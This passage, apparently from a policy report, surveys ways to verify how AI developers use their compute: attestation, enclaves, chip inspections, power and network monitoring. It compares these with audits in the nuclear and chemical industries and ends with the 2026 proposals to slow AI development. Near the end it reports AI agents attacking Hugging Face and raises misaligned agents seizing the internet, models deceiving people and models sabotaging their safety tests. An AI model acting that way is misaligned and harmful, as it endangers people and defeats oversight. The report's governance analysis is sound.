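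An auditor can avoid part of this difficulty by counting hours of chip use instead of operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data center that keeps a register of what its chips have done. The auditor confirms the entries, and the owner then tries to show that too few unverified hours remain for a forbidden training run. Over 90 days, the company above has 216 million chip-hours to account for.

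In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) worked out a version for AI companies. Each company would log every job's chip-hours, purpose, chip type and model. They thought companies under pressure could cheat the basic version too easily, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. For the company above, 6% is equivalent to 6,000 chips running unnoticed for all 90 days, enough for about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

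Such gaps matter because a company can move forbidden work to unmonitored chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly any limit on AI research therefore needs an account of computing power, even a rule that doesn't mention it, such as a delay before a company uses a new model internally. Such an account would also address the question METR had to leave open when Anthropic dropped the check on how it divided its computing power.

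### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation makes such accounts harder to falsify. It gives a distant party a signed statement, produced by the hardware, of what software a machine is running. It takes four steps:

1. **Root of trust.** The manufacturer builds a secret key into a protected part of the chip, where the owner cannot read it, and certifies that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
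2. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, it computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short digital fingerprint, and changing a single character of a program produces a completely different one.
3. **Signature.** The chip signs the hash with its secret key. It usually includes a random number that the checker has just sent, so that the owner cannot reuse an old report.
4. **Check.** The checker confirms the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the software both sides agreed on.

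An attestation is only as reliable as the things a checker relies on to verify it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three: the chip's own protections, an up-to-date record of the expected measurements, and the manufacturer.

An AI server contains ordinary processors as well as AI chips, so the checker needs evidence about both. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the AI chip's report inside the main processor's report, and a single signature covers both. The server repeats the check periodically because a report made at startup soon becomes out of date. Several independent validators receive the reports, so that no single validator can falsify the result.

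Attestation can prove that a machine ran an approved program at one time without revealing what it ran at other times. To get a complete record, the checker needs chips that start only with approved system software that logs every job. Otherwise the company could leave out the attestations that incriminate it.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor that protects the data and programs inside it from the machine's operator. It encrypts its memory, so even someone who controls the operating system cannot read it. Many iPhones use one to store the data for face recognition.

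In 2020, enclaves were common on ordinary processors but not on the specialized chips that train large models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that the security features they recommended for these chips could be expensive, because each new chip design would need its own features. They thought that guaranteeing a model would never leave a particular chip was especially promising.

Early evidence on speed was encouraging. In one experiment, each pass through the data took about 5% longer when a small image model was trained inside an enclave (12.9 minutes) than outside it (12.3 minutes). The model was also slightly less accurate, at 90.8% instead of 92.4%. But the experiment used an ordinary processor, and the overhead could be very different for thousands of AI chips that constantly exchange data.

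Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have since built or announced such protections for AI chips, usually under the name confidential computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers Nvidia's version on the H100 the most relevant to AI governance. Its main limitation was that the versions reviewed there could not protect a job spread over several AI chips, whereas a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would remove this limit.

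An enclave can also host confidential tests. Both sides read the testing program in advance. The hardware releases the developer's encrypted model and the auditor's encrypted questions only to that program, which produces a signed result. UK AISI has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. To guard against secret questions that might extract its model's weights, the developer can limit the program's output to something as short as "pass" or "fail".

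*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) presents a working system that starts the software running the model only after the AI chip has passed attestation. The system also tells users what information leaves it. The outgoing requests that the researchers captured at the receiving end matched what users had been told.

Another technique does not require trust in the chip's manufacturer. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and several universities, describes FlashProve, a system in which a developer commits to one model and then gives a mathematical proof with each response that this model produced it. The proofs would show whether customers get the same model that the auditors tested, but not how the developer trained it. In 2023 Shavit judged that cryptographic proofs were still far too slow for frontier training.

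### Shavit's plan for checking training runs

Shavit proposed a three-part plan to let governments find out whether a company or another country had broken a rule about large training runs. Such a rule might limit total computing power, forbid certain data or require a test of the finished model.

First, each chip occasionally records what it is working on. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the model's weights, which change during training. At random moments, built-in software pauses the chip, copies its piece and stores a hash of the copy where the owner cannot alter it. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before a copy is made.

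Second, the developer keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. Anyone who repeats the training from the transcript should get weights that match the stored hashes. Repeating all of it would take as much computing power as the original run, so the inspector repeats only a few randomly chosen stretches and checks that each produces weights close to the next model copy recorded in the transcript.

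Third, governments keep a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the factories. Inspectors then pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. If the developer cannot produce a transcript that matches a hash, or refuses to cooperate, the inspectors treat this as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would.

The hardest step is telling a true transcript from a forged one. Even an honest repetition of the training doesn't match exactly, because small differences in the hardware accumulate, so the inspector has to allow some error. A forger can exploit that allowance, and researchers had already defeated the original version of the method for comparing stretches of training. Shavit suggested several defenses. Developers could be required to start every run from weights produced by a known random process, which would stop them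 from passing off one long run as several short ones. They could also commit to their data and settings before training, when they cannot yet know which weights the chips will record. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret. Shavit left finding a provably secure method to later research.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip. If a fraction *x* of a company's chips did undeclared work and the inspectors choose *n* at random, the chance that they find at least one is

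1 − (1 − *x*)^*n*

If *x* is 1% and *n* is 300, the chance is about 95%. When the company has many more chips than the inspectors check, the result hardly depends on how many it has:

| Share of chips that did undeclared work | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| **1%** | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| **0.1%** | 3% | 26% | 95% |

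Random checks of a company's chips find the largest secret runs most easily. In the earlier account, the unexplained 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would have occupied 36% of the company's chips for 90 days, so ten random checks would be about 99% likely to find at least one of those chips. A run on 1% of the chips would be harder to find, but it could do only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, roughly what Google used to train its PaLM model in 2022.

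These figures assume that every chip involved kept a record, but Shavit's own calculation allows for chips that by chance recorded nothing. A chip that records its weights once every ten days on average has about a 5% chance of making no record in 30 days, which lowers the 95% above to 94%.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor chips worldwide. Assuming the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 of them each year to catch any run of 10^25 FLOP within a month with 90% probability. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But ten times as many chips would require ten times as many inspectors to catch a run of the same size.

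### Proving what data a model learned from

A training run of permitted size can still break a rule if it uses forbidden data, such as code for hacking into computers. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for ways a developer could prove which data it had used to train its model.

One of their methods relies on the fact that a model predicts an example unusually well for a short time after training on it. An inspector with copies of the model from different stages of training can look for this temporary improvement. If the transcript lists a document at a certain point but the next copy does no better on it than on similar documents, the developer probably didn't train on it at that point.

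Choi and colleagues' other method lets developers commit in advance to the source of the random choices made in training, such as the order of the data, and prove later that they kept to it. Without this commitment, a dishonest developer could try many versions of these choices until one suited its forgery. In experiments, the team's checks caught a wide range of forgeries, including every known attack on earlier methods of this kind.

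It is easier to show that a developer used the listed data than that it used nothing else. A small amount of extra data changes a large model only slightly, and an inspector who has never seen that data cannot check for the brief improvement a model shows on data it has just trained on.

### Watching chips from outside

Both schemes need access to a company's training records, and Shavit's also needs special software on every chip. Inspectors could instead attach measuring devices to existing chips. For example, a company might claim that it is using certain chips only to answer customers and not to train models. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the electric current a chip draws could support such a claim.

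Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for more than 23 hours. A program learned the current's patterns during the permitted uses, when the chip was idle or answering questions, then raised an alarm for any other pattern. In the main test, permitted work alternated with training episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The program detected all 188 training episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

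Earlier detection programs learned from examples of cheating, and some did badly against tricks that were not among those examples. One program's detection rate fell to 43%. Kimpson's approach needs no such examples, but it does need an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the program learns to accept training as normal. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recordings was enough to hide one kind of secret training completely, and the program raised no false alarms that might have warned the inspectors. The experiment was also limited to a single chip, a very small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector.

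Inspectors could also monitor the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device on these cables that computes a hash of everything that goes in or out. The inspector receives only the hashes and later selects some to check. The company must then produce the original data for those hashes inside a secure facility, where both sides can check that the declared work gives those results. If the company had misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks would reveal this with 96% probability.

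Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A simple optical device splits the light in the cable to the inspector, so the company can confirm that only hashes leave. The device also rewrites the timing and labels of the data, which a company could otherwise use to hide messages. This design makes it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it does not directly stop a company from training one. It works only if guards make sure there are no other connections.

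Another option is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry text to and from customers, but not the huge volume of updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. To check this, inspectors would need to see the cables but not the company's code.

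### Laws about where chips are

Legislators have focused on where chips are. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes large-scale smuggling that undermines these controls.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some means of showing whether anyone has diverted them. A chip could do this by answering signals from servers at known locations. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers from the server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. The bill also allows simpler methods, such as inspections.

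The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November 2026 Congress was considering whether to include the bill in its annual defense legislation.

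*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out two weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections, although random ones would be much harder to prepare for, and it gives the government up to a year to impose the requirements.

A more basic limitation for competing developers is that the bill would reveal where chips are but not what they are doing, and it covers only chips sent abroad or moved within a foreign country. Anthropic would learn nothing from it about a data center that OpenAI uses in Texas. The secure keys and chip records the bill encourages could still later help with checking training runs.

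### Combining methods, and how ready they are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines these methods into six layers. One uses the chips' own security features, and two use outside devices, one on the network and one on the power supply. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. Each layer should be able to reveal a violation by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

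Each layer has to check the declared work, make sure that known data centers do no undeclared work, and look for secret data centers, among other tasks. A sensible cheater will exploit the task that inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 99% of false reports from a known data center but only 40% of secret data centers, the chance of catching a determined cheater is closer to 40%.

Estimates of readiness vary widely from one method to another:

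| Method | Readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centers and count chips | Possible immediately, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Little new technology needed | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* |
| A demonstration device that hashes network traffic | A few months for a small team of engineers | Cankaya and colleagues |
| One design for a secure processor added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
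| Enclaves on AI chips, secure enough for regulation | Needs research and development | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Most other technical methods | Years of research and development | Scher and Thiergart |

Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in November 2024, and work has sped up since. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting in May on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system for use between rival states, which engineers could quickly add to existing data centers, in principle with parts already on sale.

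The technical tools for verifying AI workloads were not ready to use in December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert (David (in Somerville), 2026). Countries that agreed to stop training AI models that month would probably have had to shut down data centers and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let them turn the data centers back on for permitted work, which would make an agreement much cheaper to keep.

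### What the hardware cannot settle

Attestation can prove that a model got a certain score on a safety test, but not that the test was any good. A company could also account for every chip-hour and still train a dangerous model, if the rules allow runs of that size.

Limits on computing power also weaken as algorithms improve. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in three years. The company in the earlier account would then need only 12,500 of its chips for a month, and a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would no longer cover the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that such rules probably cannot keep an ability out of reach forever, but can give people time to understand it and prepare defenses. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI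 Research*, argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well, although these are much harder to monitor.

Hardware protections also have a poor record. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips several times. Makers of AI chips compete on speed, which often conflicts with security. They usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chips, so fixing one might mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Shavit assumed that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's attestation, so his plan includes inspectors who look for damage.

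Chip tampering matters most between hostile states. A company that tampered with its own chips to deceive a competitor would need the help of several employees, any of whom could report it, and might face prosecution for fraud. Imperfect attestation could therefore be good enough for two companies in the same country well before it is good enough for the United States and China.

Inspections can also leak secrets, the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Shavit proposed using a small group of computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The developer would load its transcript onto them, they would run the agreed checks, and the inspector would learn only whether the developer had passed. But building computers that both sides trust is itself difficult.

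If a company truthfully reports how much computing power it has used, rivals can use the total to estimate how capable its next model will be. An auditor could reduce this risk by publishing only whether the company stayed below an agreed limit.

Finally, verification adds to the cost of being careful. Developers would have to pause chips to record weights, store enormous transcripts and repeat parts of their training. Shavit thought they would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. In the worked example based on Askell and colleagues' paper, a developer needed to be 75% confident in its rival when care cost it 3. If verification raised that cost to 4, it would need to be 83% confident, so the evidence would have to raise its confidence by more than eight points to outweigh the added cost.

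## Safety checks among rivals in other industries

Checks on AI developers are too new to show whether they make anyone more careful. Other industries have used outside checks for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. American chemical companies promised to reduce pollution, but at first no outsider verified their progress. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed the rules for hiring and paying pollution auditors at randomly chosen factories and compared the results with those at the rest.

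### Inspections by other nuclear companies

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough, and that the industry should set and enforce its own higher standards. That year the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

INPO was evaluating each plant about every 17 months when GAO, Congress's auditor, published *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). More recently it has evaluated them every two years, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. INPO staff and experienced people from other nuclear sites spend two weeks watching the plant operate and reviewing its data. Their report lists strengths and areas for improvement, and the plant's managers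 say what they will do about the problems. INPO also studies breakdowns and warns other plants that could have the same fault. By 2026 it was monitoring plants continuously between visits, and companies could compare their results with the rest of the industry (American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026)).

INPO has no legal power over the plants and relies heavily on embarrassment. According to Reliabilityweb, chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst at a closed session each year. They also have to attend a meeting about the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). In the same article, Michael Morris, who chaired a large power company, said he always knew what was happening at its nuclear plant but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

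A bad evaluation can also cost money. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed insurance rates among the reasons INPO works, along with numerical grades and pressure from the rest of the industry. INPO sends its reports to an insurer that the nuclear companies sponsor, which covers property damage and the cost of replacing lost electricity. Jack Devanney, a blogger who supports nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership voluntary only in theory.

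INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants, does its own inspections and can fine companies. The NRC requires its inspectors to read INPO's reports but tells them not to base regulatory action on what they read. This gives a plant's staff less reason to hide problems from INPO. But King and Lenox noted that INPO had twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

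INPO keeps its reports confidential. It told GAO that publication would make people less candid, and that companies worried about criticism might aim only to meet the legal minimum. But GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. GAO recommended that the NRC issue such notices anyway. Confidential reports can still reassure competitors if the competitors see them.

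### Why INPO's effect is hard to measure

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes INPO's self-regulation as a surprising success. The title refers to nuclear executives' belief that a disaster at one plant would harm them all. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's own Nuclear Energy Institute, reports 20 years of consistent improvement in worker safety, public safety and reliability.

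Ellis's slides give a more precise figure. From 2007 to 2014, the typical American reactor could supply about 91% of its maximum output. This shows that the plants were reliable, but not that they were safe. The data also begin 28 years after INPO was founded and hardly change, so they cannot show what effect INPO had.

INPO inspected every American plant, so there were no uninspected plants for comparison. Other things also changed after 1979. The Nuclear Energy Institute credits the companies' own safety culture and the NRC as well as INPO. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasizes new regulations and stronger enforcement after the accident, and traces any safety culture in the industry to anti-nuclear protest movements.

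Cost may also be part of the explanation. A plant that breaks down less often sells more electricity, so its owner has a commercial reason to fix many of the faults that INPO finds. To that extent, the nuclear record fits the view that companies take precautions when these cost little, as well as the view that they take them because others are watching.

### Responsible Care without outside checks

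The chemical industry also had a reputation to protect. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program, begun in 1989, had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required them to keep reducing waste but set no amount. King and Lenox pointed out that a company could in practice satisfy it by using less office paper.

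To test whether the program worked, King and Lenox used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business.

Companies that joined tended to be larger and better known than nonmembers, and they polluted more than similar companies. Across the industry, toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years. After the program began, nonmembers improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about the same rate. Membership may have acted as what King and Lenox called a smoke screen, protecting careless companies from outside pressure by making them hard to tell from careful ones.

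Members may have looked worse only because they reported their emissions more fully, so this result doesn't show that the program did harm. King and Lenox found no clear effect when they controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that comparison depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

### What certification added

The industry later brought in outside auditors. According to a federal government report cited in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King and Lenox's research had a direct role in improving the program. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that the trade association announced compulsory certification in 2002 and launched it in 2005. Accredited firms had to audit every member's headquarters and some of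 its plants by the end of 2007, and members had to renew their certificates every three years.

In the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, and found no clear effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic used a similar method on 1,136 plants in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. Serious accidents are rare, so this study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

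The result was probably disappointing in part because the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. They did not hold it to any particular level of emissions, so a company could pass and still pollute more than its competitors.

Certification of this kind can be useful. Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies of ISO 14001, the international standard on which Responsible Care modeled its certificate, and both found that certified plants reduced pollution more than others. But companies chose to seek the ISO certificate, whereas Responsible Care required every member to be certified, including any that had joined mainly for appearances.

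The NRC had learned a similar lesson, that inspecting a plant's management systems was not enough. In 1984 one of its teams inspected the management of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The plant later had a series of equipment failures that the NRC had not foreseen from inspections of this kind, and the agency replaced these inspections with ones that also examined the machinery.

### The trial in Gujarat

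The best evidence on auditors comes from a randomized trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The regulator already required heavily polluting factories to submit an outside audit every year, for which the auditor visited three times to measure pollution in the factory's smoke and wastewater.

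Under the old system, the rules barred any firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But each factory chose its own auditor and paid it about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

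Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how well their figures matched the repeated ones.

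Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges repeat measurements at factories in both groups. These are the shares of pollution readings within the legal limit, calculated from the trial's estimates:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| **According to the auditors** | 85% | 67% |
| **According to the repeated measurements** | 56% | 62% |

At least a third of the readings that auditors reported as within the limit under the old rules were really above it, compared with at least about 8% under the new rules. The false readings also clustered just below the limit, where they would attract the least attention.

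Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. But reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect.

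Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Almost all of this reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, since the factories that cleaned up were the ones with the most to fear from an honest report. When a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

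For AI races, the trial is strong evidence that better auditing can change behavior when a regulator is ready to punish. It does not show that companies take more care once they know their competitors do, because the factories were responding to the regulator, not to one another.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that, per factory, the new rules cost $1,300 and produced benefits worth $7,300. But the trial lasted only two years, and they warned that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

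### Conditions that mattered

The shared downside that Askell and colleagues described can lead competitors to set up a check, as it did after Three Mile Island. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill made the same argument for an oil industry version of INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's view that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on "its lowest-performing members".

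But the chemical industry had a shared downside too, and its companies could still be tempted to leave the work to others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem. An industry can also repair its reputation through publicity without becoming safer. Gujarat's factories, by contrast, reduced pollution even though the trial did not make one factory's pollution harm the others.

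Sanctions are the clearest difference between the successes and the failure. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, and nuclear companies faced higher insurance costs and a powerful regulator. Responsible Care's early members faced no comparable penalty in practice. King and Lenox thought sanctions might have to come from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result.

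Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. The nuclear companies fund INPO together, so a plant that dislikes its evaluation can't hire a more lenient inspector. AI evaluators often work without pay, but developers still choose them. Under rules like Gujarat's, developers would pay into a common fund, an outside body would assign the evaluators, and a second team would repeat some of their tests without warning.

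This would be harder to arrange for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and far fewer groups can thoroughly assess a frontier developer. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggested that in complex fields such as financial auditing, each assignment might need to last longer than a year.

Finally, a check has to measure the danger people care about. The oil company BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. Yet in 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The Deepwater Horizon commission's *Changing Business as Usual* quotes investigators who found that BP had measured and rewarded preventing individual workplace injuries instead of controlling major hazards. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it tracked how often its model refuses dangerous requests but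 not whether the model might sabotage its own safety tests.

### Why AI is a harder case

The most important difference between the nuclear and AI industries is how much a company gains by coming first. A nuclear company gains little when another company's plant runs badly, and it may lose a great deal if that plant has an accident. Government regulation also limited competition between nuclear companies, which made it easier for them to let one another's engineers spend two weeks inside a plant. An AI developer that gave its rivals similar access might reveal trade secrets or lose its place in the race.

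A larger prize also calls for larger sanctions. A higher insurance bill may make a nuclear company repair a pump, but it would probably not persuade an AI developer to give up a lead it expected to be decisive.

Safety standards for AI are also unsettled. In Gujarat the limit for particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and two teams could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. No comparable limit or instrument exists for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. If two evaluators disagree about that risk, nobody can easily tell which was careless or dishonest, so paying them for accuracy would be hard.

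AI also changes much faster than these industries did. INPO visits every two years, and Responsible Care's certificates last three. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, so a certificate could still be valid long after the model it covered was obsolete. Embedded evaluators and continuous monitoring would fit this pace better than periodic visits.

New institutions can be slow to develop, too. The chemical industry launched compulsory certification 16 years after founding Responsible Care. The nuclear industry founded INPO within months, but only after the Three Mile Island accident had frightened every company in it. AI developers may not have 16 years, and waiting for an accident to bring them together could mean one much worse than Three Mile Island.

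## The 2026 proposals to slow down together

In 2026 several frontier developers said they wanted competitors to work more slowly so that safety could keep up, which none of those industries had asked for. Some also began letting in outsiders who might be able to check whether they had slowed down. Their proposals are the closest thing so far to a real test of whether rivals slow down when they can check one another.

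Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already proposed such a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and agree beforehand what to do when a model fails a test. The developer of a failing model would pause certain work and tell the others, which would pause related work too. They would study the danger, add precautions and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

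A developer that discovers a danger normally has to choose between ignoring it and falling behind. Under this scheme its rivals stop when it does, so it loses much less ground by reporting the danger. But a developer might avoid looking hard for dangers that would stop its own work, and a rival that hears of a failure might keep working in secret.

Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to hold developers to the rules: public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor, and a law. A shared auditor would make failures harder to hide, because the auditor, rather than the developer, would report them. They also warned that antitrust law could be a serious obstacle, and it became one in 2026.

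### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text. The signatories say that AI could help create a much better future, but that this is not guaranteed. They note that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than anyone can understand or control. The signatories say society may then need the option to buy time, but every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow all of them at once.

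The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 signatures that evening, 267 of them anonymous. By August 2 the number had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. According to a rough count quoted by Mowshowitz, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz also noted that Musk's company was missing.

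Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

If the companies are in the prisoner's dilemma that headline describes, tools for checking one another will not be enough. Many signatories seemed to have an assurance game in mind. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that nobody is willing to stop alone, so everyone has to coordinate. But people in either game could truthfully say this, and the companies risked little by signing because the statement didn't bind them to anything.

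Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement was too soft. He pointed out that experts disagree about whether AI has a small or a very large chance of destroying civilization, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this way about its safety. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

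### Amodei's three steps

At the start of the year, Amodei had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple, and that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would continue. But he left room for a slight slowdown if export controls kept advanced chips from those countries, since democracies could then use some of their lead to build AI more carefully.

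By September, Amodei wanted the slowdown, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was just as badly aligned but more capable could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet.

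He also thought developers could now make better use of extra time. When people called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak to deceive anyone in a sophisticated way or act coherently on their own, so he thought researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models show many of the problems researchers need to solve. He believed even one or two more years of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

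His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team of outsiders lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
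3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

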